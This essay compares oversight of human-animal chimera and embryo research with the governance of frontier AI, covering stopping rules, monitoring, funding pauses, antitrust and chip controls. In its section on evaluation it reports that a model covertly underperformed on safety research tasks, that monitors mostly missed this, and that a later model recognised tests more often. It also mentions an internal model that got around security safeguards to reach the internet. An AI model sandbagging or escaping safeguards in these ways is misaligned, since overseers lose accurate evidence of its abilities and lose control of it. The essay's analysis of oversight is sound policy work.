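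The group still wanted Weissman to check, and to do so in stages:

1. He would first examine the brains of fetuses. A mouse's cortex, for example, has barrel-shaped clusters of neurons that process signals from its whiskers, and a human's has none. Finding barrels would suggest that the human cells were forming a mouse brain.
2. If the brains looked like those of mice, he could let some animals be born and watch how they behaved.
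3. If he saw human-like structure or behaviour at either stage, he would stop and take further advice.

Starting with fetuses makes ethical sense. Weissman planned to kill any mouse that showed signs of humanness, but those signs would also be the best reason to think killing it was wrong. Checking before birth makes it less likely that anyone will face that choice.

### Mice that learned faster

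The worry then faded for a while. Insoo Hyun told WVXU (2025) that the neural stem cells people had feared did not do well in another species' brain. Glia, the brain cells that are not neurons, did much better.

In 2013 Xiaoning Han and colleagues, working with Maiken Nedergaard and Steven Goldman at the University of Rochester, reported an experiment to test whether astrocytes could help explain why humans think better than rodents, according to *Recent molecular approaches to understanding astrocyte function in vivo*. Astrocytes are glial cells that help regulate signals between neurons. The team injected human glial progenitor cells, which can become astrocytes, into the forebrains of newborn mice with weakened immune systems. The cells spread through the cortex and the hippocampus, a region important for memory, according to the review *Human astrocytes*. They grew into large, complex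 astrocytes like those in people, and calcium signals travelled through them about three times as fast as through the mice's own astrocytes.

The mice also learned better. They were quicker to associate a tone or a place with a shock, to find the escape hole in a maze, and to notice that an object had moved. *Modeling and Targeting Neuroglial Interactions with Human Pluripotent Stem Cell Models* adds that the mice showed stronger long-term potentiation, a lasting strengthening of connections between neurons, which scientists think underlies memory. Han's team transplanted mouse glia into other mice, which did not improve. That control is the most important part of the experiment for reviewers because it shows that the surgery and the extra cells were not enough to explain the gain.

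These mice did ordinary mouse things unusually well. A committee would probably have let the work continue if its rule was to stop when human-like behaviour appeared, but it would have paused the work if the rule was to stop when the animals differed from other mice.

Later experiments showed how hard the effects are to predict. In 2017 Martha Windrem and colleagues gave newborn mice glial progenitors made from the cells of people with schizophrenia, and the mice became anxious, avoided company and slept badly. In 2022 another team used human glia carrying a mutation that causes inherited Alzheimer's disease. *Human PSEN1 Mutant Glia Improve Spatial Learning and Memory in Aged Mice* reports that the cells survived for at least 18 months, most of a mouse's life, and that the mutation was associated with better spatial learning and memory, especially in males. The team urged caution in interpreting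 this, but a reviewer would probably have predicted the opposite.

### A human cortex in a mouse

Human neurons began to do well in animals once researchers transplanted organoids, small pieces of tissue that grow from stem cells and organise themselves. In *Maturation and circuit integration of transplanted human cortical organoids*, Revah, Gore and colleagues (2022) put organoids resembling human cortex into newborn rats. The human neurons responded when the researchers touched the rats' whiskers. When the team used light to activate the human cells, the rats' behaviour changed, according to Santa Clara University's *Crossing neural boundaries*. The Transmitter's *Human cortical organoids forge functional circuits in rat brains* also reports that the transplants influenced behaviour. Hyun says that organoids have brought the old fear back "in full force".

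In the rats, human neurons had to compete with a rat cortex that matured much faster. Sergiu Pașca's laboratory at Stanford, which had done the rat work, removed most of that competition in a study published on 16 September 2026. Cottier explains in *Transplanted human 'mini brains' mesh with mouse minds to form active neural circuits* that the team deleted a mouse gene that controls the formation of the cortex and hippocampus. The mice were born with about half the normal brain volume. The researchers placed four organoids of about 100,000 neurons each into the empty space, and within a few months the grafts had grown to about four million neurons.

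EconoTimes' *Human Grafts Made Up 91.9% of Engineered Mice's Cortical Tissue* gives more figures. The pups were 5 to 17 days old at transplant. Two months later, scans found grafts in 25 of 29 mice (86.2 per cent). In a separate group of 14, the grafts grew 4.7-fold between the second and third months. In seven mice measured at three months, human tissue made up 91.9 per cent of cortical volume.

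That startling percentage refers to a very small cortex. A person's cortex has about 16 billion neurons, 4,000 times as many as one of these grafts. The deeper parts of the mouse's brain were still made of mouse cells. Move the Needle's *Inside the mice growing human brain tissue* (2026) also notes that the grafts had not matured and lacked some of the structures that a human cortex forms as it grows.

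The behavioural results are harder to interpret. The team tested the mice in a three-armed Y-maze, where a mouse that remembers where it has been tends to choose a different arm next. Normal mice and mice with grafts did better than chance, but mice that lacked most of their cortex and had no graft did not. This result alone is weak evidence that the graft restored memory, because two groups can score almost the same even when only one does better than chance. The researchers say they have not shown that the human neurons were necessary or sufficient for any particular behaviour.

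A second experiment simulated a lack of oxygen around birth. The team lowered the mice's oxygen over an hour, then kept it at 5 per cent, about a quarter of the normal level, for five hours. Two days later, the mice with grafts walked differently, while mice without grafts did not show the same change. The human tissue also reacted more strongly than the nearby mouse cortex.

Scientists disagree about how far the human tissue had joined the mouse's nervous system. Stanford Report's *Researchers create advanced model for studying brain development, disorders* (2026) describes "working connections" to the mouse's brain and on to the spinal cord. Simon Schäfer of the Technical University of Munich, quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on human derived brain organoids in mice*, thinks the study documents the anatomy of the connections well but not their function. Schäfer's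 more cautious reading fits the results better, because the study leaves open whether signals from the graft reached the mouse's own circuits, although fibres that reach the spinal cord could carry them.

The grafts also produced von Economo neurons, which scientists had never documented in organoids grown only in a dish. These cells may be important for social cognition. Someone reading the 2007 advice literally might treat them as a human-like structure and a reason to pause, even though elephants and dolphins have them too and a type of cell is much less than a human brain architecture.

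### What committees watch for

The Stanford mice had more human cortex than any committee in 2007 had been asked to approve, but under the ISSCR's categories the transplant needed no specialised stem cell review, because the pups had already been born. The ISSCR does require an animal research committee to review such work, with added expertise in stem cell or developmental biology. It also requires four precautions for modified animals:

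- Researchers first establish baseline data on how ordinary animals of the species behave.
- They run small pilot studies to see whether the change affects the animals' welfare.
- They keep recording anything that departs from the norm for the species.
- They report to a committee that can change the experiment while it is under way and, if necessary, withdraw animals from it.

Pașca's team went further. Stanford's stem cell and animal committees reviewed the work, and the researchers took advice from bioethicists and an external committee that included patient representatives. Pașca and Greely had worked together on the ethics of such research since 2018, according to the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Building a framework for oversight of neural organoid and assembloid research*. The researchers want ethicists consulted again before anyone lets grafts mature longer or tries the method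 in monkeys.

Deciding what to record is difficult. The National Academies' *The Emerging Field of Human Neural Organoids, Transplants, and Chimeras* (2021) lists several abilities that people have called uniquely human, including empathy, learning by imitation and reasoning about what others intend. Other animals have many of these in some form, and scientists disagree about how to test for them. The report therefore advises researchers to look for differences between chimeric and ordinary animals of the same species instead of "human-like" abilities.

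If researchers do find a difference, the National Academies suggest that they might pause and consider whether it is a small enhancement or a change in kind. This improves on the 2007 advice because a committee can compare two groups of mice without first agreeing on what makes a mind human. It also leads to more pauses, since Han's fast-learning mice and Windrem's anxious mice would each have caused one.

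### Do the rules pick out the right animals?

In *Rethinking the Oversight Conditions of Human-Animal Chimera Research*, the philosopher Monika Piotrowska finds two reasons for giving certain animals extra review and argues that the animals singled out do not match those reasons.

One reason for extra review is that human cells might give an animal new capacities. A mouse that could remember pain and dread its return could suffer in ways that other mice cannot. But if the concern is capacities, the origin of the cells should not matter. Piotrowska imagines one mouse with human cells and another with elephant cells, both of which become unusually empathetic. Both could now suffer in the same new ways, yet only the experiment with human cells would get the extra review. Something similar happened in 1999, when Joe Tsien's team at Princeton bred mice that learned and remembered better because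 their forebrains made more of one receptor protein. The mice contained no human cells, so rules for chimeras would not have applied.

The other reason is lineage. Research rules protect all human beings, including those with very little awareness, because they are human. If transferring human cells into an animal made it a kind of human offspring, the animal might deserve the same protection. But Piotrowska sees no reason to think cells in the brain are more likely to create that relationship than cells anywhere else, so concern about lineage cannot justify singling out brains.

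The National Academies answer her only on a side point, noting that some other animals can also remember or anticipate pain. If anything, this supports her view that reviewers should look at what an animal can do. Their advice to compare chimeric animals with ordinary ones also supports her view, since it would work equally well for her elephant-mouse.

A better, practical defence of the rules is that reviewers need an early warning sign, because they have to choose which proposals to examine before anyone knows what the animals will be able to do. Piotrowska says there is no obvious reason to believe human cells are especially likely to change an animal's cognition. But Han's experiment, which she cites, gives a reason to believe this, because human glia improved learning and mouse glia did not. The experiment did not test glia from elephants or any other species, so it only partly supports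 her opponents.

Human cells are therefore a reasonable way to decide which proposals need a closer look, as training compute is for AI models, but a poor guide to how to treat the resulting animal. If the elephant-mouse is in distress, it needs the same care. As for lineage, the separate ban on breeding chimeras with human eggs or sperm already addresses the most plausible route to human offspring. Piotrowska leaves that route aside because Greely considered it very unlikely to work.

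### Testing a mouse and testing a model

The steps of monitoring a chimeric animal have close counterparts in AI evaluation.

| Step | Mice with human brain cells | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Ordinary mice, and mice given mouse cells | The developer's previous model |
| Proxy | A maze, to measure memory | A set of known software flaws, to measure hacking ability |
| Small trial | A few animals before a larger group | Tests during training, then access for a few users |
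| Continuing observation | Vets and keepers watch for distress or unusual behaviour | Automated monitors and staff check what the model does |
| Withdrawal | A committee removes animals from the experiment | The developer pauses or withdraws the model |

The baselines differ more than the table shows. Biologists have studied laboratory mice for over a century, and they usually want a chimeric mouse to be normal apart from the change they are studying. An AI developer compares a new model with one that may be only a few months old, and the new model is meant to do better. If developers paused whenever a model differed from its predecessor, they would pause for every model. They therefore use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability they set in advance.

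Both fields also depend on proxies. A maze measures one kind of memory, and a mouse may do well in it for reasons unrelated to its human cells. A model that exploits every flaw in a test may still fail against a real, well-defended network. Success is usually stronger evidence than failure, because a model that breaks into a system has shown that it can, while a failure may only mean that the testers did not bring out the model's full ability, for example by giving it better tools or more time.

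Biologists can also count the human cells in a mouse's brain after it dies, regardless of how it performed in a maze. AI developers can inspect a model's parameters and its activity as it works, and OpenAI uses such signals in its monitoring. But nobody can yet tell everything a model can do from its parameters, so developers still rely mostly on its behaviour.

### When the model knows it is a test

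A mouse may behave oddly in a test because it is frightened or dislikes being handled, but it does not know that a committee will use the result to decide whether the experiment continues. Some AI models appear to understand their situation much better.

OpenAI reported on 4 November 2026, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. The company gave it matched coding tasks with different stated purposes. Astra completed about 16 per cent of the graded items when the work was described as research on making AI more capable, and about 10 per cent when it was described as safety research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

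The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, and OpenAI says that for many of these tasks an open refusal would arguably have been right. A refusal would also have been much easier to interpret, because it shows that the test measured the model's willingness and not its ability. Someone who sees only a score of 10 per cent may conclude that the model is weak.

OpenAI found the gap by comparing two versions of the same work, much as Han's team compared human and mouse glia. Such comparisons need a lot of data. If the items were independent, testers would need about 490 in each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between rates of 10 and 16 per cent at the usual level of statistical significance. They would also have to guess which difference in framing matters, and a model might hold back because of something they hadn't thought to vary.

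The result shows that a leading model can underperform without being told to. When OpenAI released Astra in September, it reported that the model could do badly on tests undetected if researchers told it to. These tasks were research work, not tests for dangerous abilities, so the result does not show that Astra hid a dangerous ability.

Later in November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces. Its system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, also records more signs that the model recognised when it was being evaluated. The more often a model recognises tests, the less its good behaviour in them reveals about what it does when it thinks nobody is checking, though it could behave just as well then.

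### What would "stop if it appears" need in AI?

A "stop if it appears" rule suited Weissman's experiment because the few mice would have stayed in their cages while Greely's group considered what to do. The developer of a frontier model would have to choose a warning sign that appears well before the feared ability. The National Academies describe a similar idea for brain tissue, in which researchers would identify the neural features that a morally important capacity requires and limit them with "safety margins".

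The margin depends on how fast ability grows and how much of it a model might hide. Suppose a model's score on a dangerous task doubles every four months, and two months pass between a test and an effective halt. The score grows by a factor of √2, or about 1.4, in those two months, so the developer must stop at about 71 per cent of the feared level. If the model also hides as much ability as Astra did, scoring 10 where it could reach 16, the developer must stop when the measured score is 0.71 × 10/16, or about 44 per cent of the feared level. Both assumptions are illustrative, but in either case a threshold set at the feared level would be too late.

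Developers would also need evidence that does not depend on the model's cooperation. They could compare matched tasks, as OpenAI did, and look at records of ordinary use, which contain fewer signs of a test. When the evidence conflicts, a cautious rule would be to treat the model as having the ability until someone shows otherwise, roughly as OpenAI did with Astra in August.

Someone must have the authority to stop the work while it is in progress. The ISSCR gives that authority to animal committees, which can order changes during an experiment. An equivalent committee for AI would need to see test results as they arrived, and its orders would have to cover further training and internal use as well as public release. A company may also be running thousands of copies of a model when the warning sign appears, whereas a mouse withdrawn from an experiment has no copies.

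The 2007 advice to Weissman was to stop and consult, not to abandon the experiment forever. An AI rule could work the same way if it stated beforehand what evidence would allow work to resume. Otherwise, a developer losing money during the halt would have a strong reason to call the warning a false alarm. Some warnings will be false alarms, as Han's clever mice probably would have been. A rule could limit the losses from these by requiring an outside examination at the first warning sign and a full halt only if the examiners could not explain the sign within a fixed time.

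## Why did scientists comply, and would AI developers?

Embryo scientists have had four main reasons to obey time limits, review committees and stopping rules: if they didn't, they could go to prison, lose public funding, fail to get published or lose the respect of colleagues. These pressures are much weaker on AI companies, which raise their own money, keep much of their work secret and fall behind rivals when they stop. But AI companies need scarce chips and enormous data centres, so governments could police frontier training more easily than embryo research.

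Criminal law is the strongest of the four pressures where it applies, as it does to British scientists who keep an embryo past day 14. The United States has no comparable federal law for embryos or chimeras, so its history is better evidence of what the other three pressures can do.

### The American funding pause

President George W. Bush asked Congress in 2006 to outlaw human-animal hybrids. *The Facts on Human-Animal Chimeras* notes that Congress has never banned chimeras, despite several attempts. The federal government has mainly controlled this research through funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and the NIH has repeatedly changed its terms. In 2000 it refused to fund any research that combined human pluripotent stem cells with an animal embryo. The Bush administration revoked that rule the next year and did not replace it with another rule on chimeras. From 2009 scientists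 could get grants to put these cells into early pig or rodent embryos, but not into monkey or ape embryos.

On 23 September 2015 the NIH again stopped funding some research. It announced that it would not fund studies that put human pluripotent cells into the embryos of other vertebrates before gastrulation, the stage when the three germ layers form, "while the Agency considers a possible policy revision" (NIH, 2015). Scientists could still apply for money to add human cells at later stages.

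Accounts of what prompted the pause differ. Progress Educational Trust's *Call to end US federal funding ban on chimera research* quotes an NIH official who said that applications in the field were increasing. The Trust's *NIH to lift moratorium on human-animal chimera research* says that nobody had yet applied for money to grow organs in sheep-human or pig-human embryos. Both could be true if the applications were for more basic work.

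Eleven researchers objected to the pause in a public letter, according to Stanford Medicine's *Researchers urge lifting of NIH funding restrictions* (2015). They argued that earlier studies did not support the ethical worries and that ongoing discussion between scientists and bioethicists was enough to keep the work responsible.

In August 2016 the NIH proposed to lift the pause and tighten two other limits. Its *Next Steps on Research Using Animal Embryos Containing Human Cells* (2016) would have extended the ban on funding primate experiments to embryos younger than a blastocyst, and the breeding ban to animals in which human cells of any kind might become eggs or sperm. A steering committee of federal employees would have considered most other experiments on early embryos. The NIH hoped to issue the final rule by January 2017 but never did. Its *Stem Cell and Developmental Biology Policy*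 still lists the 2015 notice among current restrictions.

The pause was meant to last only while officials considered the question, but it has lasted eleven years. It would continue until someone took the politically awkward step of ending it, so nobody had to defend a permanent ban. A pause on AI development could persist in the same way, although AI companies would have far more money than chimera researchers to spend on getting it lifted.

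The NIH used the same method again in January 2026. It stopped accepting new embryonic stem cell lines for its registry of lines that federally funded scientists may use, and it asked for ideas on how to rely less on such cells (NIH, 2026).

### What continued without federal money

American chimera research continued during the 2015 pause. MIT Technology Review's *NIH Plans to Lift Funding Ban on Human-Animal Hybrids* reports that scientists at the Salk Institute and Stanford were already doing this work, with several dozen sows and sheep carrying fetuses that might contain human cells. Private donors supported the Salk team, which published its human-pig results in January 2017, while the pause was in force.

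Scientists had not let any of the animals be born, out of caution. No funding rule required this of privately funded teams, so it is some evidence that professional norms can restrain people whom funding rules don't cover. But the scientists may have given up little. Rudolf Jaenisch, a biologist at MIT, said that as far as he knew, none of the experiments had worked, because no human cells had survived to contribute to the animals' bodies.

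The pause probably slowed the research and limited it to laboratories with other sources of money. The government also lost some influence, because a federal grant comes with conditions and reporting requirements, and a scientist without one has less reason to tell the NIH anything.

### How the rules differ between countries

Legislators wrote many of the laws on chimeras to protect human embryos. *Time to rethink the law on part-human chimeras* (Koplin and Savulescu, 2019) shows that several of these laws do not cover putting human cells into an animal embryo, which is how researchers would grow a human organ in a pig.

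| Country | Status of putting human stem cells into an animal embryo | Main restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Outside the legal definition of a chimeric embryo | Ordinary rules for animal research |
| Canada | Also outside the legal definition | The main research funders forbid it |
| UK | The embryo law applies unless animal DNA predominates | Criminal law for embryos it covers, animal research licences for the rest |
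| Japan | Allowed past 14 days, including transfer to an animal's womb, since 2019 | Local and national review |
| China | No specific criminal ban | Guidelines and local review |
| United States | Legal under federal law | No NIH money for work on early embryos |

In Australia, it is a crime to put even one pig cell into a human embryo, but a scientist could apparently put human cells into a pig embryo and bring the animal to term without breaking the same law. Switzerland has a similar gap because its lawmakers banned putting human embryonic stem cells into animal embryos but did not anticipate reprogrammed adult cells. Canada's funders closed the gap in its law by refusing to fund such work, which was effective because Canadian scientists have few other sources of money on that scale.

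These differences gave scientists a reason to move. Hiromitsu Nakauchi, whose team grew rat pancreases in mice at the University of Tokyo, took much of his work to Stanford, partly because Japan did not let researchers grow chimeric embryos past 14 days or transfer them to a womb. Soon after he arrived, the NIH paused its funding for this research. Japan dropped its limit in March 2019, and that summer it approved his plan to grow human cells in mouse and rat embryos almost until birth. He intended to seek permission to use pigs later.

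Juan Carlos Izpisua Belmonte, who led the Salk pig work, took part in the human-monkey experiments in China. The Spanish newspaper El País reported in 2019 that the team had gone there to avoid legal obstacles. Researchers in China also grew part-human kidneys in pigs in 2023.

Strict rules in one country therefore moved some of the research without stopping it. But only a few laboratories had the skills and contacts to move, and their moving didn't expose anyone elsewhere to disaster. If a part-human kidney is first grown in Guangzhou, American scientists lose prestige and perhaps some patents. A government that believes AI will decide the balance of military power has far more reason to worry about research moving abroad.

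### He Jiankui

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to disable the CCR5 gene to make them resistant to HIV. Their father had the virus, but fertility clinics could already prevent him from passing it on by washing his sperm.

Chinese guidelines had forbidden pregnancies with gene-edited embryos since 2003, but they carried no criminal penalty. Investigators in Guangdong province found that He Jiankui had raised the money himself, deliberately avoided supervision and used a forged ethics approval. His university dismissed him in January 2019. That December a Shenzhen court convicted him and two colleagues of practising medicine illegally. It sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000.

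Most of the usual pressures failed to stop him. A funding agency could not withdraw money he did not need. Leading journals declined his paper, but he announced the births in online videos. Other scientists condemned him almost unanimously, but only after the twins had been born. A few American scientists had heard about his plans earlier and some had advised against them, but none made the plans public in time.

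The punishment may still have deterred others. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to edit embryos to prevent inherited deafness, but his country's health ministry called such work premature and he did not start a pregnancy. China also made the rule much stronger, and since March 2021 anyone who implants a gene-edited human embryo there can be imprisoned for up to seven years.

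He Jiankui's experiment needed a small team, a cooperative clinic and some laboratory equipment. A norm that thousands of scientists respect can fail if one scientist expects to become famous by breaking it. Frontier AI has far fewer developers, each with hundreds or thousands of staff, so one rogue scientist is less of a danger. A greater danger is that a whole company decides to break a norm and has the money to do it.

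### Money, secrecy and reputation in AI

No grant agency has that kind of power over the leading AI companies. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's initial public offering in November 2026 raised $81 billion. The maximum fine for one violation of California's frontier AI law is about 0.001 per cent of that sum. The EU's fines can rise with a company's turnover, so they are much harder to ignore. No law in force in the United States makes it a crime to train a model past a capability threshold.

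Revenue also gives AI companies a reason to continue that an embryologist at day 14 does not have. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can drive "a race to the bottom". According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), he has also given examples of Anthropic giving up business, such as holding back its Mythos model for four months and turning away firms controlled from China. These were real costs, but Amodei chose the examples to defend his company, and a company that gives up some revenue to protect its reputation may still benefit overall.

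Journals have even less influence over AI companies. A biologist usually has to publish an experiment to get credit for it, so editors can demand evidence of ethical review. An AI company can sell access to a model without explaining its training methods, or use the model privately to improve the next one. It may want to publish safety research, but it can leave out whatever would help a competitor.

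Professional standing is the most promising of the four pressures, because AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of skilled people. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes an open letter from summer 2026 in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to create tools for deliberately pacing the development of automated AI research.

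Amodei (2026) describes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* how recruitment can spread good practice. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible policy, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the policy.

This resembles the way a scientific society enforces its norms, except that employees judge the company as well as one another. It works best for policies that rivals can copy cheaply. A company that offered to abandon its next model would please some recruits but lose others, and it would also lose much of the money it uses to pay its staff. Employees can also own shares, so the people best placed to object may become richer if the company goes ahead with the model.

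### Would competitors stop together?

Only a handful of companies build frontier models, which should make an agreement easier. But they sell competing products, and American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they offer. In embryology, by contrast, the ISSCR's eleven-person working group could discuss a limit openly and recommend it to everyone.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), the plaintiffs treat public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders as evidence of an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work need not wait for one.

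An antitrust case against companies that slow down together looks weak if the only evidence is their public statements, because they may have reached the same view independently. But a slowdown is much more likely to last if each company can rely on the others, and a promise between them is suspect under antitrust law. Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down a professional engineers' ban on competitive bidding and rejected the argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

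A government could solve this problem by imposing the limit itself, since obeying a law is not conspiring with rivals. It could also issue guidance on which safety discussions are lawful. In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance.

Without a shared rule, a company has to decide whether stopping alone would do any good. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley gives the usual argument against stopping alone. Suppose a company believes that things have an 80 per cent chance of going well if it leads and a 60 per cent chance if a rival does. By that estimate, stopping while its rivals continue would lower the chance by 20 percentage points.

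The answer can change if stopping might persuade rivals to stop too. Suppose that a general halt would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95 per cent, and let *q* be the probability that the rivals follow. Stopping is better when 95*q* + 60(1 − *q*) is more than 80, which requires *q* to be above about 57 per cent. A company that expected its example to have little influence would continue.

The weakness of this argument is that every company can make it. If Anthropic and OpenAI each put their own chance of success at 80 per cent and the other's at 60, at least one of them is wrong, but both will keep going. Embryologists rarely faced this problem. A team in Cambridge that stopped at day 13 did not have to worry that the world would be worse off if a team in New York reached day 15 first.

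### China and open-weight models

Rivalry between countries makes a shared limit even harder to achieve. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He says American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of each other and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By those figures, a year's pause in the United States alone would erase the whole lead.

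In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) draws a different conclusion from the same short lead. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Since no American lead is long enough for that, he wants an early pause to show China that the United States is serious, followed by negotiations. If the negotiations failed, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

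The two men disagree mainly about how long it will take to make advanced AI safe, and nobody has good evidence for either a short or a long estimate. If a year or two is enough, an American lead might be nearly long enough, particularly if export controls extend it. If the work takes a decade, the United States needs an agreement with China whatever its companies do.

Open-weight models shorten the time available. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and the best American one was about six months behind. If the three-month gap holds, an ability that a company releases behind careful filters in January could be available in April in a model whose filters anyone can remove.

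No biological norm has faced quite this problem, because a laboratory that breaks the 14-day rule does not hand every other laboratory the embryo.

But the gap depends partly on what the leading companies do. As Lifland and colleagues point out, Chinese companies can train their models on the outputs of stronger American ones, a method called distillation, and can steal algorithms or models. If American companies slowed down, there would be less to copy or steal, so Chinese companies would slow somewhat too. Nobody knows by how much, and Chinese developers also do a good deal of original research.

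### Chips and data centres

Governments have one clear advantage in limiting AI, because training a frontier model is harder to hide than growing an embryo in a dish in a benchtop incubator. Barnett's figures in *The Closing Window* suggest that training a frontier model can take 100,000 advanced chips. If each needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, the data centre needs 140 megawatts, more than 100,000 American homes use on average. A company can't easily hide the power lines, cooling equipment or electricity bill.

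The few factories that make the most advanced chips also depend on lithography machines that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, can build. A government that controlled these supplies could deny chips to a developer that refused inspections, much as the NIH denies grants. The chips would be harder to replace than a grant, because no private donor can supply them.

Moving abroad would also be harder for AI developers. Nakauchi could continue his work in another country with some colleagues, cells and laboratory space. An AI company could move its engineers and models just as easily, but it would need another large data centre, which takes years to build. It could instead rent computing power abroad, so a country with strict limits would need to cooperate with the other countries that have large data centres.

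The United States already uses chips as leverage, though mainly to stay ahead of China and not to enforce a common limit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei supports three bills on the subject. One of them, the Chip Security Act, would originally have required exported chips to report their location. The same technology could help inspectors count chips under a treaty, but China has little reason to accept inspections from a country that is trying to keep the chips away from it.

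A data centre also looks much the same from outside whether its chips are training a new model, improving an old one or answering customers' questions. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic's announced delay might be part of its normal cycle, with the company using its chips for later stages of training. Inspectors would therefore need records from the computers as well as photographs of the site.

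The advantage that chips give governments will shrink as the compute needed for a given ability falls. It is greatest now, while a frontier training run is still one of the most conspicuous projects a company can take on.

### Anthropic's delay as a test

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced a limit that no law required. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company would use the time to protect the model's parameters better and improve its alignment, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, and had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse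 improved.

Amodei said that no security incident had prompted Anthropic's delay. OpenAI's delay in September came after an internal model got around security safeguards to reach the internet, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Anthropic's delay is therefore a better test of voluntary restraint, because a company that stops after an accident may only be repairing the damage.

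Anthropic also adopted, as an experiment, a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. Britain's embryo rule also sets a 14-day period, but it requires scientists to stop their research at the end of that period rather than wait until then to begin.

The wait is easy to count, but Anthropic decides when training has finished, which models advance the frontier, and which research counts as improving capabilities. The first decision matters because developers keep improving models after the main run. An embryologist has much less freedom to decide when fertilisation happened.

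Lifland estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, about 5 to 7 per cent of its length, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so when pretraining starts in January, it can use whatever the company's researchers have learned since November.

Waiting before using each new model could matter more, because the delays add up over successive models. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much this would delay superintelligence, in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. Lifland estimates the delay for two earlier points.

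| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months for 60 to 90 days | About 3.5 to 5 months for 60 to 90 days | 126 days |

These figures assume that developers keep the waiting period in place for as long as progress is rapid. Both sets of estimates come from the same underlying model, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. They are also medians of very uncertain forecasts. The delays are short because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model during each wait, and it is only slightly worse.

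Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days for everyone, which an agency could lengthen. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) criticises him for not adopting the longer wait alone. Häggström calculates that even if six more generations of models remained before people lost control, and no progress happened during the waits, waiting 14 days for each would gain only 84 days. He argues that a company that might destroy the world should delay doing so whatever its rivals do.

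The criticism is fair if Anthropic's example would not help its rivals to overtake it with something more dangerous. Amodei answers that six weeks is already "very substantial" when the leading companies are only a few months apart. Both can be right, because the main weakness of voluntary restraint in a close race is that a delay can use up much of a company's lead and still gain the world very little time.

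ABC News reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. One day's rise is weak evidence, since investors may have been reacting to something else, but it weakens the claim that shareholders will never tolerate a delay. They might react differently to a year-long delay.

Outsiders still have to take most of this on trust. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post thinks an employee would expose a fake pause, which is plausible at a company that many people joined because of its safety promises. Amodei says Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the same access as employees. They could check whether the chips set aside for pretraining were really doing something else, provided the company let them publish their findings.

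Complying will be harder for Anthropic in January if its safeguards are still not good enough and a competitor has just released a better model. The Cambridge embryologists who stopped in 2016 knew that the law would also stop their British competitors, but Anthropic would have to extend its delay without knowing whether anyone else would wait.
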